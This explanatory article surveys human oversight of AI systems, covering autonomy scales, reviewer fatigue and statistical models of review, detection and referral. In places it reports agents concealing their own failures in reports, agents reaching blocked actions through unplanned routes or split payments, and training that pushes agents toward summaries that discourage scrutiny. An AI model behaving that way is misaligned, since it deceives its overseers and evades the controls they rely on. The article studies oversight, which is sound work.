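# Human oversight of AI systems of limited capability, and how to tell when it is no longer adequate

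## What human oversight means and how an AI system can be limited

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Examples include a radiologist checking a program's reading of a head scan and an engineer approving commands before a coding program runs them. Organisations rely on oversight because they want to use systems they do not fully trust, and monitoring by a competent person seems to make those systems safe enough to use. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act also requires human oversight of systems that the law classes as high-risk. Whether oversight makes a system safe enough depends on the task, the person and the system, and the system changes fastest of the three.

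### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, offers a useful working definition of human oversight. An organisation deliberately assigns one or more people to monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and to intervene when professional judgment, a fixed criterion or the law calls for it. On this definition, oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

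A company can name a reviewer, train the reviewer and log every approval, but its oversight is still ineffective if it doesn't reduce harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, lists four things a reviewer must have: good enough information to judge by, enough time to study it, the power to intervene, and some way to change what happens next. Without them, approval becomes a formality. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt a similar list from earlier work, with two further conditions: reviewers must be in command of themselves (not exhausted or drunk), and they must want to do the job properly. That motivation may be hard to sustain when checking an AI system's work is a daily job. When Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers,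 many went through the answers one by one and found this method both ineffective and frustrating.

Gaube and colleagues' main example is an AI tool that analyses a head scan for acute bleeding in the skull, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor then reads the image and decides on treatment. The tool may miss a bleed, delay a diagnosis or prompt unnecessary treatment.

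Oversight can reduce those risks in three ways, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which the radiologist takes over when the tool fails or is given a scan outside its competence. This works if the failure is visible and the radiologist knows enough about the case to step in. The second is error detection, in which the radiologist has to notice when the tool gives a confident wrong answer. That depends on whether anyone could detect the error from the available information and whether this radiologist can. The third is synergy, in which the radiologist overrules the tool when it is wrong and leaves its answer alone when it is right, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone. Synergy is hard because a reviewer who changes a correct reading adds a harm that the tool did not cause. It also requires the reviewer to contribute something the tool lacks,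 which presumably gets harder as tools improve.

A radiologist looking at one scan cannot see everything that might go wrong. Suppose that the tool misses slightly more bleeds in older patients. Each miss looks like bad luck, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of scans. For this reason Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. The radiologist corrects the report on this patient before anyone acts on it.
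- **Systemic oversight** deals with behaviour over many cases. A developer or clinical safety officer notices that the tool's accuracy is drifting, and has it recalibrated or retrained.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer at the hospital might use patient reports to order retraining.

The layers need ways to communicate. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake must be able to report it to someone with the power to suspend the tool or restrict it to certain patients. The oversight scheme consists of the people, checkpoints, monitoring software and powers to stop the system. Adding people to the scheme does not always strengthen it. When Gaube and colleagues analysed a hiring system, they found two designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

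### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on oversight often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. In *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a human in the loop is directly involved in the process, a human on the loop supervises a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a human out of the loop is absent from it. These terms have a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch defined in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and use force only on a human command.

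*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the vague spatial picture of a person "in" or "on" the loop with a causal one. A person in the loop is a gate, meaning that the process produces no effective decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, meaning that the process runs by default and the person can stop or change it. The difference shows if the person falls asleep, because work stops when the person is a gate and everything goes through when the person is a switch.

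The terms apply to single decisions, so more than one can apply to the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car also picks its own route around traffic, which the driver may override, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver is out of the loop in any ordinary sense while the car brakes. The driver can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are, which Baum and Laux count as a third, anticipatory form of control.

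Baum and Laux conclude that oversight is always a role on the loop. They argue that someone who must act before a process can run is part of that process, and that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them is in the loop but oversees nothing. Others use the terms more loosely. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) treat the human in the loop as a common approach to oversight, though they too insist that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable.

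Some of this disagreement is about words, since Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles and warn only that the roles conflict. A checkpoint, where the system must stop until a person approves, can be part of an oversight scheme if the approver has the preparation and the power to refuse. But their argument implies that the number of checkpoints does not measure how much oversight there is. A checkpoint prevents the system from proceeding without a reviewer, but it does little to prevent a bored reviewer from approving carelessly. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

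### Capability, action space and autonomy

How much oversight an AI system needs depends on its capability, action space and autonomy, which people often don't distinguish when they call a system "powerful". Capability is what the system can do when someone has prompted and equipped it well. Its action space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how much it decides its own steps without a person's approval.

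The three can easily vary separately in AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over several steps. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that an agent's tools set its action space, while its configuration sets its autonomy. Users can configure the coding agent Claude Code to carry out many steps from one prompt, for instance by changing its default permissions, without changing the underlying model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. It contrasts an agent that can use only a calculator with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The second has the larger action space but may have less autonomy.

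Terminology varies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, counts an agent's tools and credentials as part of its technical capability, and separates capability from authority. The distinction that matters for oversight is still between what a system has the means to do and what it has permission to do.

An organisation that uses an agent can quickly reduce the agent's action space or autonomy. It has less control over the agent's capability, which depends mostly on the model and can rise sharply when the organisation installs a new one.

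### Two kinds of limited system

A "limited AI system" can mean a system that cannot do much, such as a vision model that labels objects in a camera image but cannot plan or act. It can also mean a capable system with few permissions.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a system of the second kind at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. Engineers there review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. The system queries databases, reads engineering drawings and runs calculations to size equipment. Its designers judge that it could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but they let it only advise, which is one level lower in their scheme of autonomy levels. They restrict it because nobody can check its outputs against an independent ground truth, the right interpretation often depends on an engineer's tacit knowledge,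 and engineers cannot remove wrongly sized equipment from the well. They argue that under this restriction, a failure is a flawed recommendation that a human reviewer can catch.

That argument depends heavily on the reviewer being able to catch a flawed recommendation. If nobody can verify the outputs independently, and judging them takes tacit expertise, flaws will be hard to catch. ExxonMobil does help its engineers by running physics checks and other deterministic tests on the system's work. Even so, when the system's permissions are restricted in this way, oversight still depends on what the reviewer can notice.

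*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a research agent that is technically able to write a valid order to a broker but is not permitted to place one. If the software that passes orders to the broker enforces this rule, it blocks the agent's order, however able the agent is. Permissions enforced this way restrict an agent's actions without changing its abilities, and they are a firmer safeguard than an instruction telling the agent to stick to research.

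If the agent's report instead goes to a trader who is allowed to place orders, a persuasive but mistaken report can lead the trader to make the same bad trade. As Stein notes, an agent that has only tools for reasoning cannot act by itself but can still deceive its users. It can do so without intending to. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports conceal their own failures, and a reviewer who relies on such a report starts with a false understanding of what the agent did.

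If the agent also has a web browser or can run code, the order function may be only one way to reach the market. Stein gives an everyday example of the same problem: ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through code that holds the right access tokens. If an administrator removes only the dedicated tool, the other two routes stay open. A weak system would probably never find them, but a more capable one might while following an ordinary instruction. Enforcing the rule at the point where the consequential action happens covers every route that passes through that point, but somebody has to identify the point first.

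A weak AI system's lack of ability is itself a safeguard, and it covers even actions that nobody thought to forbid. When a capable system has tight permissions, the only safeguards are the written restrictions and the reviewer. An organisation can therefore lose the first safeguard by installing a better model and leaving the permissions unchanged.

### Why limits now come mostly from permissions

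By late 2026 many organisations have made that move. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability by "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours of software work, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few very long tasks. By November the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

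These figures describe software tasks, and a 50% horizon means that the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length, so reviewers still have many errors to find. Ability also varies by type of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Current systems are still limited by their ability on work like this, but on coding tasks with checkable results, agents are increasingly limited by what their operators allow.

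Operators seem to be letting AI agents do more. Stein tracked public tools for these agents and found that the share of use going to tools that change something, such as by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, and some downloaded tools may never be used, but the increase is large.

### When oversight is adequate

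Oversight is adequate when it keeps the expected harm left after review below a limit that someone stated in advance. Expected harm, put loosely, combines how often the system goes wrong, how often review fails to stop the error, and how bad the result is. Harm that reviewers themselves cause, by blocking or spoiling sound work, belongs in the total as well. (The formula comes with the mathematical models of review.)

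The limit should be stated in advance because someone has to choose it, and a person who chooses after seeing the results can make almost any scheme pass. Baum and Laux observe that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". A hospital might decide that no more than one scan in a thousand may leave review with a missed bleed. A mediocre tool with an alert radiologist could meet that limit, while a better tool with an overworked radiologist could exceed it. Adequacy depends on the combination of system, task, permissions, reviewers and workload, so a finding of adequacy for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

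Anyone who wants to know whether a given scheme is adequate therefore has some factual questions to answer:

- How often does the system produce wrong or harmful outputs in actual use, and how much damage does each kind do?
- What share of them does review stop (the catch rate), and what share of sound outputs does it wrongly stop (the false alarm rate)?
- Does the catch rate hold up when reviewers are busy, when errors become rare, or when people have grown used to accepting what the machine proposes?
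- What happens to it when the system becomes better at the task than the reviewer?
- Do the permissions really block the actions that they are supposed to block, including by routes that nobody planned for?
- Which measurable signs show that a scheme is failing, and do they appear early enough for someone to change it before the harm occurs?

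## Scales of autonomy and the human role at each level

Measuring how well a person supervises a machine requires first deciding what that person's job is. Engineers have written scales for this since the 1970s. Although most run from a person who does everything to a machine that does everything, they were designed for different decisions, so a level on one scale does not convert into a level on another.

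### Three scales from engineering

The best-known scale comes from work on remote-controlled submersibles. In the 1970s divers were nearing the depths at which they could work safely, and nobody could build a robot that would do varied underwater jobs alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a human operator and a computer might share control of such a vehicle and its mechanical arms. Their ten levels, paraphrased, are:

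1. The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer lists the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer chooses an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
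7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

The important break is between levels 5 and 6, because an operator who does nothing blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. This is the difference between Baum and Laux's gate and their switch. Levels 7 to 10 differ mostly in what the operator finds out afterwards, which matters because people can't undo mistakes they don't know about.

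A single autonomy level is too coarse to describe many systems, because a computer can gather most of the information without making any of the decisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A tool that looks for bleeding in head scans does much of the analysis but leaves treatment entirely to the doctor, while a car's automatic emergency braking system performs all four stages.

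This model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

Carmakers had a narrower matter to settle, namely who is driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known by its number, J3016, defines levels by the roles of the user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. The division is roughly the one in SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), an early summary of the standard:

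| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over if the system cannot continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | All |
| 1 | Person and system | Person | Person | Some |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Some |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Some |
| 4 | System | System | System | Some |
| 5 | System | System | System | All that a human driver could manage |

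The "some" in the last column is the operating domain, the conditions a feature's designers built it for. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an industry guide, lists road type, speed, weather and geographic area as examples. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that levels apply to features, not whole vehicles. The same car might have a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and only a Level 2 feature for other roads. A higher level also does not imply a more capable machine, since a Level 4 shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace may have an easier task than a Level 2 system on a motorway.

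At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must stay ready to take over. The driver has to respond in time to the car's request and react to certain faults, such as a blown tyre. In an earlier edition, SAE International (2016) specified that a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after its request. The same edition warned that a system able to drive may still be unable to deal with its own failures, which is why Level 3 still needs a person. A Level 4 system must reach a safe state even if nobody responds, although operators of driverless cars may still have remote staff to assist the cars.

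### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

The same AI agent can do many kinds of work, so its developer has more freedom than a carmaker to decide what to leave to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Developers can use the levels to decide how an agent should involve its user, and outsiders can use them to compare agents.

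Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up orders, checks the returns policy and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a €240 coffee machine arrived broken. The model, its tools and the complaint are the same at all five levels, and only the role of the shop's clerk changes.

At level 1 the clerk is an operator, who runs the case and calls on the agent for help. The clerk might look at the customer's photo first and then at the warranty. The agent can summarise the order history or suggest a partial refund, but it does nothing until the clerk tells it to. This arrangement suits high-stakes work that takes a lot of expertise and for which someone has to be accountable.

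At level 2, the clerk is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the clerk edits it, perhaps choosing to judge the photo and leave the warranty terms to the agent. The two then work in parallel, and the clerk can see everything the agent is doing and take over any part of it, for instance by rewriting the reply to the customer. Level 2 makes sense when the agent is unreliable at some parts of the job, or when the clerk is still learning the job.

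At level 3 the agent runs the case and the clerk becomes a consultant. The agent might ask whether the shop would rather send a replacement to a loyal customer. The clerk can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to edit the reply directly or take over the case. A lot then depends on whether the agent asks about the right things, and early enough for the answer to change what it does.

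At level 4, the clerk is an approver. The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The shop can specify beforehand which actions need approval, such as any refund above €200. The clerk sees a request to refund €240 for the coffee machine, with the amount already chosen, and can accept or refuse. If the clerk refuses, the agent offers alternatives. A €190 refund for a toaster never reaches the clerk. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends level 4 for large numbers of low-stakes decisions, but notes that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential. A fixed limit is clearer, but it would miss a €240 refund split into two payments of €120.

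At level 5 the clerk is an observer. The agent decides on refunds and pays them. The clerk can read the log but cannot correct individual cases, and the only control is an emergency switch that stops all refunds at once. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The two exceptions it gives are closed environments, such as a simulation with invented customers, and tasks so complex that a user's interventions would demonstrably make the result worse.

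An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability, so a very capable agent can work at level 1 and a rather simple one could refund €3 postage charges at level 5. This distinction matters for safety testing. Several AI companies treat a model's success at certain long tasks, when it works alone, as a sign of elevated risk. But an agent that succeeds only after a user clicks "approve" is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

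### Certifying a level

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests before deciding whether to issue the certificate.

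If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate lapses until the developer renews it, though a minor change could go through a quicker review. For the refund agent, a new tool that edits customers' bank details would require renewal. This rule is useful because it ties an autonomy level to specific conditions, much as an operating domain does for a car.

The proposed test is less convincing. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them, the evaluators rate it level 5. Otherwise, a standby user helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until the agent succeeds. The kind of help it needed determines its level. Testing down to level 1 takes five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect.

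This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on its capability. An incompetent refund agent with free access to the shop's bank account would fail the tasks alone and pass with close help from a clerk, so the test appears to rate it level 2. Yet nothing in the shop would stop it from sending wrong payments without asking anyone. A certifier would also need to check whether the software makes the agent wait for approval, and inspecting its permissions would show that more directly than measuring a success rate.

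### What happens to people who only step in

At each level of the scales, a person does the work that the machine doesn't. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this work is often the hardest part of the job and that automation makes people worse at it. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when something went wrong.

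Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades in the same way, and Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, experience their successors would lack.

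Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A driver in a Level 3 car may get several seconds. The comparison is loose, because a road is easier to read than a chemical plant, but a driver who has been answering emails also needs time to understand the situation.

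Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company has installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator. The operator then cannot check each decision in real time, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

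The refund clerk at level 4 is in a similar position. A clerk who used to handle every claim has seen thousands of honest ones and knows roughly what a suspicious one looks like, but someone hired later to approve only the large or awkward claims lacks that experience. Medical researchers have since measured this kind of skill loss among doctors who use AI.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things go wrong and how much it costs to stop. Alarms should detect rare events, with further alarms in case the first ones fail. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should shut down automatically. Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is unrealistic, practise on a simulator. Machines should fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. If a failure would be too fast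 for people, have unacceptable consequences and be beyond any reliable automatic response, Bainbridge advised against building the process. Refunds are an easy case by these standards, since a shop can pause payments for an hour at little cost and have its clerks settle some claims unaided every week.

Much of this rested on argument and fairly few studies, but later experiments gave it some support. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task in a laboratory at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the execution of actions improved performance most while everything worked, but when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

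The link is weaker outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, two researchers who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that models of levels of automation may describe operators of complex systems poorly, and that the models' predictions often don't match practice. They want research to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real plants face. A designer can use a level to anticipate where trouble might arise, but would be unwise to rely on it to predict how a particular team will perform.

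### The mental load of approving

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and use part of it to criticize the scales themselves. They cite the model of Parasuraman and colleagues and the five user roles as examples of work that describes how the user's role changes but not the mental demands of each change. Being an approver is harder than it sounds, because doing it properly requires a person to judge each request with expert knowledge of the task, foresee side effects, follow a plan with many steps and remember what the agent has already done. The user also has a job to finish, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it.

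Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that was absent from the plants Bainbridge discussed. Developers may train agents on users' approvals. Tired users quickly approve smooth, confident summaries, so training can push agents towards summaries that discourage scrutiny, which makes the next round of approvals even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

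Some of their remedies are for developers. An interface can have the clerk record a decision before seeing the agent's, so the agent's figure does not anchor the clerk's judgement. For high-stakes decisions, it can prompt the clerk to state what evidence would change their mind, or show several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Developers can save the clerk's attention by having software check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether the order exists, and by grouping related actions into one review.

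The organisation that uses the agent can also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. It can drop targets that reward volume, and keep people who benefit from an approval away from the decision to approve. It can monitor whether reviewers spend less time on each case, disagree less often or stop asking for more information, and it can plant known errors to see whether they notice. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. Bainbridge worried that operators who see more artificial failures will stop trusting the machine. A shop could reduce that risk by telling clerks that some errors are tests.

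Mitchell and colleagues gathered these measures from research on attention, automation and interface design, and added a few of their own. They call for studies of how well such measures work with AI agents. They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a long plan is under way. This difference is real, but part of their evidence that people are failing to adapt consists of users' own accounts and a brain-activity study of essay writing, from which little can be inferred about approving an agent's actions.

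The scales can largely be defended against the criticism that they ignore mental load. Parasuraman and colleagues made workload, awareness, complacency and skill their main criteria for choosing a level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is more open to the criticism, but it lists meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4 and suggests that disengaged users might let a badly behaved agent gain autonomy. More importantly, nobody can measure the load of a role before defining the role. Several of the remedies also depend on such definitions. For example, a shop cannot reserve the clerk's attention for difficult refunds until it has decided which refunds the agent may make alone.

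This defence works as long as people use a level only to describe a division of labour. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* goes further when it suggests that a level 3 certificate could support a safety argument in high-stakes settings because the agent will consult its user before acting. That argument also assumes that the user will give good advice, and a certificate based on the agent's behaviour provides no evidence of that. The framework defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, and allows that to be another AI agent. In the refund example, the user could be the customer, who would approve any refund.

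SAE International's driving standard defines "role" as the role expected from the system's design, which is not necessarily what anyone actually does. A Level 3 label means that the driver should take over on request, but it isn't evidence that a particular driver is awake, so a carmaker that wants to rely on the driver may need to add a system that checks. The same holds for the tiers that firms and regulators have written for AI. A shop's records could accurately show that a clerk approves every refund above €200, even if the clerk is getting through 400 of them an hour, or one every nine seconds.

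## Mathematical models of review and referral to a person

A clerk who approves 400 refunds an hour is plainly not checking them. It is harder to estimate how much harm gets past clerks who do check, and to decide which refunds the agent should send them. Statistics, decision theory and queueing theory offer simple models for both problems. The shop's figures below are made up.

### Harm left after review

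Suppose the shop's agent proposes 10,000 refunds a month and clerks review every one. Of these refunds 2% are wrong, the clerks catch 80% of the wrong ones, and each wrong refund that goes out costs the shop €50 on average. The expected harm left after review is

number of actions × share harmful × (1 − catch rate) × loss per harmful action

which comes to 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × €50, or €2,000 a month. Without review it would be €10,000. The clerks also do some harm themselves. If they wrongly stop 5% of the 9,800 sound refunds, 490 honest customers have to wait or complain, and at €3 each that adds €1,470.

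Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use nearly the same formula for a single decision. They multiply the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. Under their assumptions, the second factor is the probability that a failed output takes effect, which in the shop is one minus the catch rate. They argue that an organisation can reduce the first two factors independently, the first by improving the model and the second by improving the controls around it.

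A better clerk doesn't change the agent's error rate, but a better agent can lower the clerk's catch rate, because the errors that disappear first may be the ones the clerk would have caught anyway. Suppose that 150 of the 200 wrong refunds are obvious, such as a refund for an order that never existed, and that clerks catch 95% of them. The other 50 are subtle, such as a refund where the photo shows a broken coffee machine but not the one the customer bought, and clerks catch 35% of those. They miss 7.5 obvious errors and 32.5 subtle ones, for a total of 40.

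Now the shop installs a better model that halves the error rate. It makes 50 obvious errors and still makes 50 subtle ones. The clerks work as before and miss 2.5 obvious errors and 32.5 subtle ones, so their catch rate drops from 80% to 65%, and the number of wrong refunds that go out falls only from 40 to 35. If the shop then lets the agent handle more expensive goods, and the average loss rises from €50 to €80, the harm left after review is €2,800 a month, 40% more than with the old model.

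For an agent that takes many steps between reviews, the share of harmful runs depends on the length of the run. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the probability of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps. The formula implies that this risk grows slightly more slowly than the number of steps, although the paper describes it as growing faster. With a 0.1% chance of harm per step, the probability is 2% for a run of 20 steps and 18% for a run of 200.

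The results of these formulas are only as accurate as their inputs. Srivastava and Sah apply theirs to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They put the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million and the chance that a failure would cause harm at 0.9, and infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But a single loss can't establish that probability, because a firm with a 1% chance of failure would have lost just as much if the failure occurred.

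### Telling wrong outputs from sound ones

A catch rate alone is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill, since a clerk who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong cases from sound ones and their willingness to reject. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses the theory to model people who decide with a machine's help, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight.

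In this theory, each refund gives the clerk an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong refunds look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The clerk picks a cutoff and rejects everything above it. Rejecting a wrong refund is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. In the simplest version the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the clerk's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. It follows from the hit rate H, which is the catch rate, and the false alarm rate FA:

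d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 5% into −1.64, so the shop's clerks have a d′ of about 2.5. The criterion, c, gives the position of the cutoff:

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

For the clerks, c is 0.4. If c were zero, the cutoff would lie halfway between the peaks. A positive value means the clerks lean towards approving.

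If a manager complains about delays, the clerks may raise their cutoff without becoming any worse at spotting errors. With d′ fixed at 2.5, the results for 10,000 refunds change as follows:

| Criterion c | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Wrong refunds stopped | Sound refunds stopped | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10.7% | 179 | 1,048 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
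| 1.0 | 60% | 1.2% | 119 | 122 | 49% |

The remedy depends on which of the two quantities has changed. Clerks with a low d′ need better evidence or training, while those with a high c may only need their manager to stop complaining. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses this distinction to state rival predictions about AI models that check other models' work. A long, careful-looking account of the work might lower the checker's d′ by making errors more convincing. Or it might leave d′ unchanged and shift c, because more steps give the checker more to doubt, so it rejects more sound work.

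Even at the clerks' original cutoff, three rejections in four are mistaken. The clerks reject only a small share of sound refunds, but sound refunds outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If only 0.2% of refunds were wrong, the same clerks would stop 16 wrong refunds and 499 sound ones, or about 31 false alarms for each wrong refund caught. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits its performance.

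Detectors for hijacked AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines one that ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless run 88% of the time. When 2% of runs are attacks, it raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. About 12% of alerts were true when all the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 4% were true when all the harmless runs were hard to tell from attacks, so a false alarm rate measured on an easy test is weak evidence of the rate in messy real use.

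The best cutoff depends on how rare errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Douer and Meyer give the standard result, which in terms of costs is that a reviewer should reject a case if its appearance is at least β times as likely for a wrong case as for a sound one, where

β = (share sound ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the shop, β is 49 × (3 ÷ 50), or about 2.9, so the best criterion is 0.43, and the clerks' 0.4 is close to it. If the share of wrong refunds falls to 0.2%, β rises to 30, the best criterion rises to about 1.4, and the catch rate at that criterion drops to 45%. So reviewers who catch a smaller share of errors after a system improves may be minimizing expected costs, rather than being lazy or suffering from automation bias. A shop that still wants a high catch rate has to give its clerks better evidence or make false alarms cheaper, for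 example by letting a clerk ask for another photo instead of refusing the refund.

### When a system should refer a case

If a review costs €4, counting the clerk's time and the customer's wait, reviewing every refund costs this shop €40,000 a month and prevents €8,000 of losses. The shop would do better to let the agent handle the cases it is sure of and refer the rest to the clerk.

The classic rule for this comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A system should refer a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of review. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If it refers the case to a clerk who never errs, the cost is R. Referral is cheaper when (1 − p) × E > R, which rearranges to

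p < 1 − R/E

If a review costs €4 and an error costs €50, an agent should refer a case when it is less than 92% sure of its answer. An agent that is 90% sure should refer the case, because acting has an expected cost of €5. An agent that is 95% sure should go ahead. The threshold rises to 99.6% if an error would cost €1,000. If an error would cost less than €4, review is not worth its cost at any level of confidence.

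Clerks do err, of course. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore proposed "learning to defer", in which a system takes account of how good the person is at each kind of case. If the clerk is right with probability h, the cost of referral becomes R + (1 − h) × E, and the agent should refer when

p < h − R/E

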